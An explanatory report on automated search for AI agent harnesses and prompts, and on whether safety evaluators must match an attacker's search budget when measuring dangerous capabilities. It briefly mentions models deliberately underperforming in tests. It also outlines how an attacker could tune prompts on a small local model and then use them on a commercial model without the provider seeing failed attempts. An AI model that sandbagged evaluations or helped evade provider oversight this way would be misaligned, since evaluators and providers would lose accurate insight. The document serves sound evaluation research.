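# Automated search for agent configurations, and whether safety evaluators must match an attacker's search

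## What is an agent configuration, and what does it mean to elicit a capability?

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. A language model takes in text and returns text. The software passes the model's text to tools such as a command line or a web browser, brings back the results, and calls the model again until the job is done or a limit is reached. Engineers call this software the harness, or the scaffold. For most of the history of agents, people wrote harnesses by hand. Programs can now search for them by trying many variants and keeping whichever scores best or costs least.

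This matters for AI safety because developers and governments check models for dangerous abilities by putting a model in a harness, giving it tasks that stand in for the danger, and reporting the share it completes. An attacker has no reason to keep to the evaluator's harness. If the attacker can run an automatic search, the evaluator's score may be too low. This possibility motivates the claim that evaluators must run the same search on the same budget.

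### A simple agent, taken apart

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes Inspect, a free software package for evaluations. *Agent Basics*, a page of the Inspect documentation, contains a complete small agent. The agent plays capture the flag, a security exercise in which the player has to find a string of characters (the flag) hidden in a practice system.

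The evaluator chooses the model when starting the run; the agent's code does not name one. The five-sentence prompt tells the model what game it is playing and what machine it is on, and instructs it to reason before it acts. The model has two tools, a command line and a Python interpreter. The harness cuts off any call to either after 180 seconds, a limit that someone chose.

The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the conversation so far, and if the reply contains a tool call, it runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back. The loop normally ends when the model calls a "submit" tool with its answer. Models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool but don't call it, so the harness answers any reply without a tool call with a message urging the model to continue.

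The conversation also serves as the agent's memory, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, which documents a close relative of this agent, an agent stops by default when the conversation reaches that limit. The builder can instead have the harness drop about 30% of the conversation or summarize it. The capture-the-flag agent is also limited to 30 messages and three submissions. It needs some step limit because a model that makes no progress could otherwise continue indefinitely, but nothing about the task requires that limit to be 30.

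The agent has seven parts (model, prompt, tools, memory, loop, step limit, number of attempts), and somebody chose each one. With only five options for each part, there would be 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and a prompt has far more than five possible wordings. Nobody tries that many by hand, which is much of the appeal of automatic methods. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, in which one agent does the task, a second grades it and a third rewrites the harness.

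In this report, a *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. A *configuration* is a model together with its harness and its run settings, such as the number of attempts and steps. A *hand-built harness* is one that people wrote and tuned.

The term "harness" is new and used loosely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits a series of LangChain engineering posts from early 2026 with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness". Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines the term more strictly, requiring a loop, an interface to tools, active management of what the model reads, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The capture-the-flag agent arguably fails this test, because it lets the conversation grow until it overflows.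 The broad sense is more useful for measuring what a model can do, since both good and bad memory handling affect a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also distinguishes the agent harness from the *evaluation harness*, which hands out tasks, records what happens and grades the results. A score for "an agent" is always a score for a model and an agent harness working together.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three harnesses on the same questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve things like web browsing and reading files. Changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the second of GAIA's three difficulty levels by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 when they are counted as failures. UK AISI warns, however, that it can be surprisingly difficult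 to hand-tune an agent that beats the simple loop across a diverse set of tasks. Both can be true because a plain harness may be close to the best all-round choice and still fall well short of the best one for the particular kind of task an attacker usually has in mind.

### Elicitation, and the two reasons for doing it

*Elicitation* means getting the best performance a model can give on a task. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break down a problem, access to tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, putting the model in a harness, and having several copies of it criticise one another. UK AISI estimates that the gains can equal those from using five to twenty times as much training compute.

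Without enough elicitation, a published score can be far below what a determined team can get. This happened with the security benchmark InterCode-CTF. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that earlier work had reached success rates of up to 40%. A team at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, then spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92% with GPT-4o. The team did this work by hand, so the result is not direct evidence about automated search.

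*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting it, building a harness for it or retraining it. Automated search for configurations falls under this heading, since it is something an adversary could use. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts a limit on how dangerously the model itself might behave when inputs in real use bring out something that the tests did not. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests is a problem of this second kind, and a better harness may do little about it.

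An evaluator can bound what human adversaries could do by having a red team, a group of people who play the attackers, attempt the same thing. Redwood Research argues that whether this bound is sound depends on whether the red team is more capable than the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more capable than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, but they are not more capable than the whole machine-learning research community. Because that community's methods keep improving, a developer has to repeat the evaluation over time. It can do so while the model stays on its own servers, where it can still respond to bad results.

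Redwood Research treats this as a comparison of labour and skill. Automatic search complicates the comparison, because an attacker with little skill may be able to make up for some of what they lack by paying for search.

Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that gives an upper bound, but in practice a measured score, taken at face value, is a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least this well. Starace points out that METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. To justify an upper bound, evaluators also need an argument about what an attacker could still add.

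### The elicitation gap

A little notation helps here. Fix a set of tasks. Let S(M, h) be the share of them that model M can be expected to complete in harness h, and let h₀ be the evaluator's own fixed harness. Let V(M, B) be the expected success of the best configuration of M that a search with budget B would find. The *elicitation gap* is then

V(M, B) − S(M, h₀).

Take an invented example. An evaluator treats a model as dangerous if it completes 50% of some set of tasks. In the evaluator's harness it completes 40%, so it passes. An attacker then tests 20 variants of the harness at a dollar each, and one of them truly scores 60%. The *search budget*, the amount spent on finding a configuration, is $20. If that is what $20 typically buys, V(M, $20) is 60%, the gap is 20 points, and the model that passed is over the line. The evaluator measured S(M, h₀) correctly. The mistake was to read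 it as V. (The $20 covers only the search. Each later use of the winning configuration has its own *run cost*, which may be higher or lower than before.)

Starace uses "elicitation gap" for the distance between what a model can do and what its harness lets it do. Nobody can measure this distance, because nobody knows the limit of what a model can do. Defining the gap relative to a budget means one could at least estimate it. A model then has no single gap, because the gap depends on the tasks, the search method and the attacker's budget. UK AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical ability, expertise and computing resources.

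V cannot fall as the budget grows, because a searcher can always leave money unspent. The gap can still be negative. A five-dollar search might well produce a worse configuration than one a skilled team built over several weeks, unless the team has published its harness and the attacker starts from it. Whether the gap changes the safety verdict also depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a rise from 46% to 51% changes the verdict, but a rise from 10% to 30% does not.

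The word "truly" matters in the example because a variant's measured score also depends on luck. Suppose each dollar pays for 25 test runs, each on a randomly drawn task, and all 20 variants have the same true success rate as the original, 40%. Their measured scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 58% on average. A winning score of 60% is therefore weak evidence that the search found an improvement.

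The standard remedy is to use two sets of tasks, a *search set* for choosing among candidates and a separate *held-out set* for scoring the winner. For example, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divided the 90 solvable tasks in InterCode-CTF into 54 for development and 36 for testing, balanced by difficulty. This removes the bias from picking the luckiest candidate, but the score is still noisy. With 36 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

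### Verifiers and repeated attempts

Any search needs a way to tell success from failure. A *verifier* is an automatic check that does this. In capture the flag, the verifier compares the submitted string with the real flag. In programming, it is often a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Research reports have no such check because, as Anthropic observes, what counts as "comprehensive" or even "correct" depends on the context. Wei and colleagues argue that verifiers are unusually common in security, because an intruder can generally see whether the intrusion worked.

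A verifier also makes it worthwhile to try the same task many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, Wei and colleagues run the agent n times on a task, count the c successes, and work out how often a random choice of k runs from the n would contain no success at all:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then average over tasks. With 12 runs and 3 successes, pass@1 is 25%, and pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%.

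An average score at one attempt can hide a great deal here. Imagine two models that both score 40%. One has a 40% chance on every task, so with three independent attempts it reaches 1 − 0.6³, about 78%. The other always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest, and it will still be at 40% after a thousand attempts. For an attacker with a verifier these are very different models. (The three submissions in the Inspect agent are something else again. They happen within one conversation, where the model learns that its earlier answer was wrong, while the attempts behind pass@k each start from a blank memory.)

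### Searching beforehand and searching on the target

An attacker can use a search budget at two times. *Advance search* happens on practice tasks, before the agent attempts the real task. *On-target search* revises the harness between attempts at the real task. The distinction comes from Wei and colleagues, who use the terms adaptation-time and deployment-time compute. In one of their experiments, an example of advance search, a model reads the agent's earlier workflows and their scores on the development tasks, then writes a new workflow to try next.

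*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example of on-target search. An agent plays the same text adventure game repeatedly, normally with up to 110 steps per game. After each game, a second agent reads the transcript and proposes new configurations. It rewrites the prompt, records which actions raised the score, adjusts settings such as how random the model's choices are, and edits the code that summarises progress. The system chooses the next configuration from these candidates and the previous one by adding each one's average score so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been tried. This lets the system try new configurations and return to an earlier one if they score badly. The model's weights never change. Of the several methods of learning between games that the paper compared, *EvoTest* was the only one to win any game outright, and it won two, *Detective*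 and *Library*.

On-target search doesn't need a held-out set, because the configuration only has to work on the target. When the target is one game, a harness that works only on that game is a success, though it would be a failure in an advance search. Likewise, an attacker with a single target doesn't care whether the winning configuration generalises.

On-target search needs a target that can return to its starting state. The adventure game resets after every round, and so does a copy of a program on the attacker's own machine. A login page that locks the account after a few failures does not reset, and Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for such targets. The attacker then has to improve the agent in advance, on practice tasks that may not resemble the real target, and gets one try.

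## How do prompt optimizers find better instructions?

Prompt optimizers do the narrowest kind of search. They rewrite the instructions of an agent, or of a simpler program that calls a language model, and keep everything else fixed. The optimizer runs the current prompt on some tasks from the search set and scores the results. It then has a language model propose a revised prompt, and runs and scores the revision. It keeps the revision if it scores better and otherwise discards it. The optimizer repeats this loop until the search budget runs out.

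Prompt optimizers differ mainly in what the model sees before it proposes a revision, and in which older prompts remain available to build on.

### From scores to written criticism

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method that shows the model very little: the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and three sample problems. The model writes eight new prompts, and OPRO scores them and adds the best to the list. The main test was GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. OPRO scored each candidate on 3.5% of the training problems (about 260). Google's PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the test problems with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", a phrase people had found by hand. With "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which OPRO found, it solved 80.2%.

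Small changes in wording had effects that a person would struggle to predict. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines that phrase with the one found by hand, scored 49.4%, worse than either.

Most of OPRO's gain came early. Its score on the training problems rose from 60.5% to 78.2% by the sixth step, after at most 48 candidates. It reached 80.2% only at step 107, some 800 candidates later, and a two-point difference on 260 problems could easily be luck.

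*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ranked list with an evolving population of prompts. It picks two prompts, compares their scores on batches of 100 problems, and overwrites the lower-scoring one with an altered copy of the other. A model writes the altered copy by following another prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt", and Promptbreeder evolves these altering prompts as well. On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, it reached 83.9% with the one-word prompt "SOLUTION".

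*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) builds its method around explaining to the model what went wrong in a failed run, which neither OPRO nor Promptbreeder does. The name refers to gradients, the numbers used in training a neural network to decide which way to adjust each weight. TextGrad uses written criticism instead. A model criticises the answer, turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. If the answer came from several model calls in a row, TextGrad passes the criticism back through them one at a time.

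In TextGrad's prompt experiments, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the prompt, while the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. Twelve rounds of three examples each raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting benchmark and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. The search used more than these 36 examples, because TextGrad also tested the prompt on a validation set after every round.

Programs that make several model calls are harder to optimize. One call might write a search query, another summarise the results, and another answer the question. Often only the final answer has a known correct value, so a programmer can't directly score the earlier prompts. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that needs a score only for the final output. The programmer writes the sequence of calls as ordinary code. An optimizer runs it on training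 questions, keeps the full record of each run that ends in a right answer, and adds the intermediate steps from those runs to the prompts as worked examples. With GPT-3.5, scores rose from 33% to 82% on maths problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that need facts from several documents. Some of the improved programs also had a different structure, so better prompts don't account for all of the gains.

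*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) added a search over the instructions themselves. Its optimizer, MIPRO, uses scores on small test batches to predict which combinations of instructions and examples will do well. It beat the baseline optimizers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, combines evolutionary search with written feedback and works on programs that make several model calls. It divides the search set into feedback tasks, used to learn how to improve the prompts, and selection tasks, used to rank them.

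1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on three feedback tasks. It records a *trace* of each run: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and any text that the grader produces on the way to a score, such as a compiler error.
2. A model reads the traces, the scores and the current prompt, and writes a new version. Its instructions tell it to include specialised facts about the task and any strategy that seems to work generally. If the program has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.
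3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If it beats its parent, GEPA scores it on all the selection tasks and adds it to the pool.

One program in the paper answers questions that need more than one document. The prompt for its second search originally contained only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's replacement is far longer. It instructs the model to search for the missing documents instead of rephrasing the question. In the prompt's example, the summary has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region. A person who had read enough failed runs could have written this prompt.

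Three tasks are too few to compare a revision with its parent reliably. If each has an independent 50% chance of success on every task, the revision is no improvement, but it will still beat its parent 34% of the time. Scoring on the selection tasks exposes most such flukes but takes many more runs. HotpotQA, the benchmark of multi-document questions, had 300 selection tasks, so each accepted revision took 306 runs. The whole budget of 6,871 runs allowed at most 21 accepted revisions.

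#### Why GEPA keeps prompts with poor averages

The obvious way to choose the next prompt to revise is to take the one with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that a search run this way tends to get stuck, spending its budget on refinements of one idea. GEPA looks at the selection tasks separately. A prompt stays available for revision only if it holds the best score so far, alone or tied, on at least one task. Here is an invented example with three prompts and three tasks:

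| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | Tasks 1 and 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 | None |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | Task 3 |

A search that kept the two prompts with the best average scores would keep A and B, which have the same strengths and both do badly on task 3, and discard C, the only prompt with an instruction that works there. GEPA keeps A and C and drops B. It then chooses between them at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each leads, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. A revision of C might keep what works on task 3 and fix the rest.

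When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average. C would therefore not be the final answer, and its value lies in what its descendants might become. (This is stricter than the usual Pareto rule, which would also keep B, because no single prompt beats B on all three tasks. Where prompts tie for best, GEPA also removes any that another prompt dominates.)

Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule by replacing only that part of GEPA. On four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the four best prompts raised it by 5.1.

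#### Gains and costs

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average held-out score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. The gains varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, while Qwen3 8B went only from 36.9 to 38.6 on a test of how well models follow precise instructions.

The searches on Qwen3 8B took between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. In the paper, reinforcement learning on the same model's weights used 24,000 runs per benchmark and reached an average score of 48.9. It did beat the searches on a set of competition maths problems, 38 to 32. All the GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86, or about $14 per benchmark, which almost any attacker or evaluator could afford.

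The prompts also carried over between models. Prompts that GEPA found using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. If this holds for dangerous tasks, an attacker could search with a small model on their own hardware, then use the finished prompt on a stronger commercial model. The commercial model's provider would see none of the failed attempts.

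GEPA can also do on-target search, using the real tasks as the search set. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write code for a specialised AMD chip. When GPT-4o could revise its code up to ten times in response to errors, the code used 4% of the chip's vector capacity on average. GEPA raised that to 31%. They call the result preliminary, and GEPA also used more compute because it ran the ten-revision agent repeatedly.

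### What a bigger budget buys

By 2026, prompt optimization no longer required a special algorithm. *AGL-SKILL* (2026) used general coding agents, including Claude Code, as optimizers, and they beat the strongest published method on every benchmark at every budget tested. Giving the agents a purpose-written guide to optimization lowered their scores more often than it raised them. This weakens any safety argument that relies on attackers lacking expertise.

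Increasing the budget helped much less. Runs with a $25 budget beat $5 runs in only two thirds of the pairings of benchmark and coding agent, and by 0.03 on average. An evaluator who spent a fifth as much as an attacker would have lost little performance on these tasks. These results don't show whether the same holds for budgets a thousand times larger, or for security work, where Wei and colleagues have tried prompt refinement.

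With very few runs, rewriting the prompt once may work better than iterating. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent reads a whole collection of traces and writes one improved prompt. An iterative search makes many decisions based on small samples, and some of them will be wrong by chance. A single pass avoids this problem but can learn only from the traces already collected, so the paper predicts that iterative search will work better when runs are plentiful.

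### Prompt search against wider search

A prompt is only one part of a harness, so searching the whole harness should work better than searching prompts alone, but published results don't reliably show whether it does. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) notes that methods use different starting points, budgets and scoring rules, which makes their reported gains hard to compare.

In *HERO*, Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison. They used GPT-5 on four benchmarks that ask for a database query or a Python function, and gave every method the same cap on runs, between 3,600 and 5,400 depending on the benchmark. They compared prompt optimizers, including GEPA, MIPROv2 (a version of MIPRO) and their own HERO-O, with the wider search from *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent rewrites the harness's code as well as its prompts. The scores below are percentages of held-out tasks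 solved at the first attempt, averaged over three repeats.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | HERO-O | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD-SQL | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 58.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 47.9 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| DSCodeBench | 44.7 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| CypherBench | 74.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 85.5 | 77.0 |

GEPA gained 4.4 points on average over the starting prompt, and Meta-Harness gained 0.1. HERO-O performed best in every setting. It resembles GEPA, but its reflecting model is given successful runs as well as failed ones, so that it can identify what to leave unchanged. HERO-O also tests each revision on at least 50 tasks before accepting it.

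The wider space contains every harness that a prompt optimizer could produce, so its best harness is at least as good as any of those. Meta-Harness evidently didn't find that harness within the budget, going through only 4 to 11 rounds of three candidates each. It was set to keep the original harness unless a candidate beat it on the selection tasks, yet on two benchmarks its final choice did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so some candidates probably won on the selection tasks by luck.

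This comparison has limitations. Each task asks for one short program, so memory and elaborate control flow are of little use. Lu and colleagues matched the number of runs but not the resources used for reflecting and proposing, and they were comparing their own method with its rivals. When they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.4, Meta-Harness beat GEPA on CypherBench, 82.5 to 76.9, but scored slightly below the starting prompt on the other three benchmarks.

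Wider search has more to improve when tasks are longer. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software bugs, *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports that successive changes to the harness's code raised the score on its validation tasks from 67.6% to 79.2%. Its search also beat Meta-Harness by 6.6 points on that benchmark when both were allowed 15 candidates. Meta-Harness's result in the HERO contest is therefore not the limit of what wider search can achieve.

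A search may not use all the kinds of edit it is allowed to make. *RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a group of agents that brainstorm ideas for a recommendation system. Searches that could edit only one agent's text finished at 3.85 on a five-point scale. Searches that could edit any agent's text reached 4.07, and those that could also add agents, remove them or reroute work between them reached 4.06. Searches that cycled through these three levels of permission scored highest, at 4.34. In a further experiment with the widest permission throughout, the model made 14 attempts to add or remove an agent when it chose the type of edit itself, and 50 when the search program chose the type in advance. This was a single workflow, but it suggests that a model asked to improve a harness will mostly rewrite instructions unless something pushes it to do otherwise.

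### What better wording cannot change

A prompt optimizer could rewrite the five-sentence prompt of the capture-the-flag agent described earlier, but it could not change the 180-second cutoff, the choice of two tools, the 30-message limit or the rule for handling conversations that grow too long.

Instructions can make up for some of this. Telling an agent with a command line to keep notes in a file gives it a rough form of memory, and telling it to check its answer before submitting adds rough control flow. But the model may not follow either instruction, whereas a check written into the harness's code runs every time. Instructions also can't add a missing tool or extend a 30-message limit.

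## How do programs that design whole agents work, and do they beat hand-built ones?

A program that rewrites the harness's code can add a missing tool or raise a message limit. The code usually comes from a *meta-agent*, a model or agent that writes and revises another agent's harness. The meta-agent uses the same propose-and-score loop as a prompt optimizer, but it can make far more kinds of edits.

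The harnesses this loop produces often beat simple hand-built ones by wide margins. Their advantage over the best hand-built harnesses is only a point or two, and sometimes there is none. The results depend heavily on what the meta-agent can read about earlier attempts.

### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the field its name, usually shortened to ADAS, and introduced Meta Agent Search, a common baseline in later papers. In this method, an agent is a single Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. The function can call a model any number of times, with any prompts, and do anything else Python can do. A framework of fewer than 100 lines handles routine jobs such as sending a prompt to the model.

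1. The program fills an archive with hand-built agents and their scores. Most of the experiments used seven, all based on well-known techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, voting among several answers, or a debate between copies of the model.
2. The meta-agent, GPT-4o, reads the whole archive, describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent and writes the code. It then reviews its own design twice, looking for mistakes and checking that the idea is new.
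3. The program runs the new agent on the search set. If the code crashes, the meta-agent sees the error message and has up to five chances to fix it.
4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, however low the score, and starts again. A search lasts 25 or 30 rounds.

One agent this search produced, for graduate-level science questions, imitates peer review. Four model calls answer the question in the roles of a physicist, a chemist, a biologist and a generalist. Three critics with other specialities then review each answer, each of the four revises its answer, and a final call decides on the answer to give. Each question takes 21 model calls. The search scored agents only on accuracy, with no penalty for running cost.

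Hu and colleagues ran the finished agents on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model than the one behind the meta-agent. The table compares their scores on held-out questions with those of the best of the seven hand-built agents and of OPRO, the early prompt optimizer. The reading comprehension row shows F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

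| Benchmark | Best hand-built agent | OPRO | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains are large in reading and maths, but in general knowledge and science they are about the size of the margin of error, roughly three points either way on each score. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 hadn't learned the facts needed for the general knowledge and science questions. A better harness can catch an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned unless it gives the model a way to look it up.

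Each of these searches cost about $300, and a search on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, cost about $500. Most of the money went on running candidate agents to score them. (GEPA's searches on GPT-4.1 Mini, a year later, cost about $14 each.)

The agents also worked on tasks and models that the search had not used, though unevenly. The best maths agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark, while the best hand-built agent scored 43.6%. On ARC, Hu and colleagues moved the three best agents from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These agents scored 38.7%, 39.7% and 48.3%, and a hand-built agent that criticises and revises its own answers scored 39.3%. The agent that had ranked first with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7%, so moving only that agent would have brought no improvement over the hand-built one.

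### Does the archive help?

Meta Agent Search keeps an archive so that the meta-agent can learn from earlier designs, but one of Hu and colleagues' results casts some doubt on whether this helps. Starting the maths search with an empty archive raised the final agent's score from 53.4% to 67.5%, although the same change lowered the reading score from 79.4 to 73.9.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested the archive directly by varying which designs the meta-agent saw before writing the next one. It saw all the earlier designs, as in Meta Agent Search, or only the seven hand-built agents that started the archive, or the seven best designs so far, which they called the evolutionary version. They ran each version on the same four benchmarks and averaged the scores over three runs.

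| What the meta-agent saw | Search set, four benchmarks | Held-out, four benchmarks | Held-out, maths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 | 41.2 |
| Only the original seven | 60.0 | 55.9 | 51.8 |
| The seven best so far | 60.3 | 55.2 | 53.5 |

All three searches improved on the best of the original seven agents, which averaged 49.0 on the held-out questions. But the meta-agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none of them. Evolutionary selection made up for this loss, scoring 12 points higher than the full archive in maths, though it did not beat the search without history, at least on the held-out average. Selection also raised the general standard of the designs. The 15 best from each search averaged 53.1 on the search set with selection, 51.2 without any history and 44.0 with the full archive.

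A search that doesn't use its earlier attempts is the same as asking for many independent designs and keeping the best one. This takes no skill, and requesting all the designs at once saves time.

El and colleagues also asked whether a search produces designs that complement one another. Mostly it doesn't. The agents tended to answer the same questions correctly, and evolutionary selection generally made them more alike. Independent designs had the highest coverage, meaning the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly. An attacker with a verifier might prefer coverage to a higher score for any single agent, because the attacker can run every design in turn and keep whatever passes. (An ordinary user who wants one agent has to recover the cost of the search, and on two of the four benchmarks the gains never did so at any scale.)

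### AFlow

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) had already blamed the archive for poor results. As the archive grows, it fills the prompt with whole programs, most of them irrelevant to the next decision. AFlow arranges the history as a tree and shows the meta-agent only the part that concerns the design it is about to edit.

Each point in the tree is a complete *workflow*, a program that calls a model in an order its code lays down. (The capture-the-flag agent is different, because there the model chooses each next step.) Each branch is one edit. The search starts from a nearly blank workflow and repeats four steps, for at most 20 rounds:

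1. **Select.** AFlow picks a workflow to edit from the three best so far and the blank one.
2. **Expand.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the meta-agent, sees the workflow's code, the edits that AFlow has already tried on it, whether each one helped, and logs of its answers. It then makes a single edit. It can rewrite a prompt, change the code, or insert a ready-made building block, such as a vote among several answers or a step that writes and runs Python.
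3. **Evaluate.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search set and averages the scores.
4. **Record.** AFlow adds the edit and its effect to the parent's list, where the meta-agent will see it if AFlow picks that parent again.

The selection step has to balance improving the current leader against trying something else. If the draw includes n workflows and workflow i has score sᵢ, AFlow picks it with probability

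P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where s_max is the highest score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The term λ/n gives every workflow the same minimum chance, and the rest favours high scores. Suppose three workflows score 55, 54 and 52 and the blank one scores 49. Their chances are then about 44%, 31%, 17% and 9%. The blank workflow never drops out, so the search can always start afresh if its leading ideas stop improving.

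In AFlow's log of a search on competition maths, the blank workflow scored 48.7%. Adding a step that runs Python raised the score to 52.4%, adding a vote raised it to 52.8%, and adding a more detailed written solution raised it to 55.1%, the best result of the search. The scores are noisy, though. AFlow tried adding a vote to the same parent workflow three times, with the same description of the edit, and got 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. The 0.4-point gain from the vote therefore means very little, even though each score is based on five runs.

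With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 on the held-out parts of six benchmarks. The best hand-built method, which votes among five step-by-step answers, averaged 76.0. Meta Agent Search averaged only 67.2, below the 72.8 of GPT-4o-mini with almost no harness. That result comes from a competitor's run of the method, with a different model and partly different benchmarks from those Hu and colleagues used, so it does not refute their results, but it does show that a search can produce worse results than no search.

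AFlow's largest gain was on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, where it scored 83.4%, compared with 73.6% for the best hand-built method. Its workflow runs each program against one of the problem's test cases and tries to repair any program that fails. The hand-built methods in the comparison use only prompting, criticism and voting, so part of the gain came from a verifier that people had supplied as a building block. Without MBPP, AFlow's average lead over the best hand-built method falls from 4.3 points to 3.2.

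The paper's best-known cost figure, 4.55%, covers running the workflow but not searching for it. On HumanEval, another benchmark of Python programs, the cheap model DeepSeek-V2.5 with an AFlow workflow matched plain GPT-4o at 93.9%. Running the test set cost about $0.03 with DeepSeek-V2.5 and $0.64 with GPT-4o. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025), which used AFlow as a baseline, reports that one search with the recommended 20 rounds cost about $44. A later method, *HierFlow* (2026), divides the task into subtasks and runs a small tree search on each.

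### Meta-Harness

By 2026 the meta-agent could be a coding agent, which can navigate a large collection of files on its own. *Meta-Harness* (March 2026) therefore saves the source code, scores, and full run traces of every earlier candidate to disk. The meta-agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, looks through these files with ordinary command-line tools and decides what to read, which earlier harness to build on, and whether to make a small edit or start over.

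In each round the meta-agent writes a few new harnesses. A quick test removes any that don't run, and the program scores the rest on the search set and saves the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. In one search the meta-agent read a median of 82 files per round, split almost evenly between old code and traces. Scoring one harness can produce ten million tokens of logs (a token is a word or part of a word). *Meta-Harness* estimates that earlier methods worked from fewer than 30,000 tokens at each step.

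The paper's cleanest test is on text classification. A model sees labelled examples one at a time, stores what it can, and then labels new cases. The three tasks were predicting criminal charges from the facts of a case, diseases from symptoms, and the starting chemicals for a given molecule. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the winning harness averaged 48.6% on held-out cases. ACE, a hand-built harness that keeps revised notes on what it has learned, averaged 40.9%. The winning harness also gave the model less text, 11,400 tokens compared with 50,800 for ACE.

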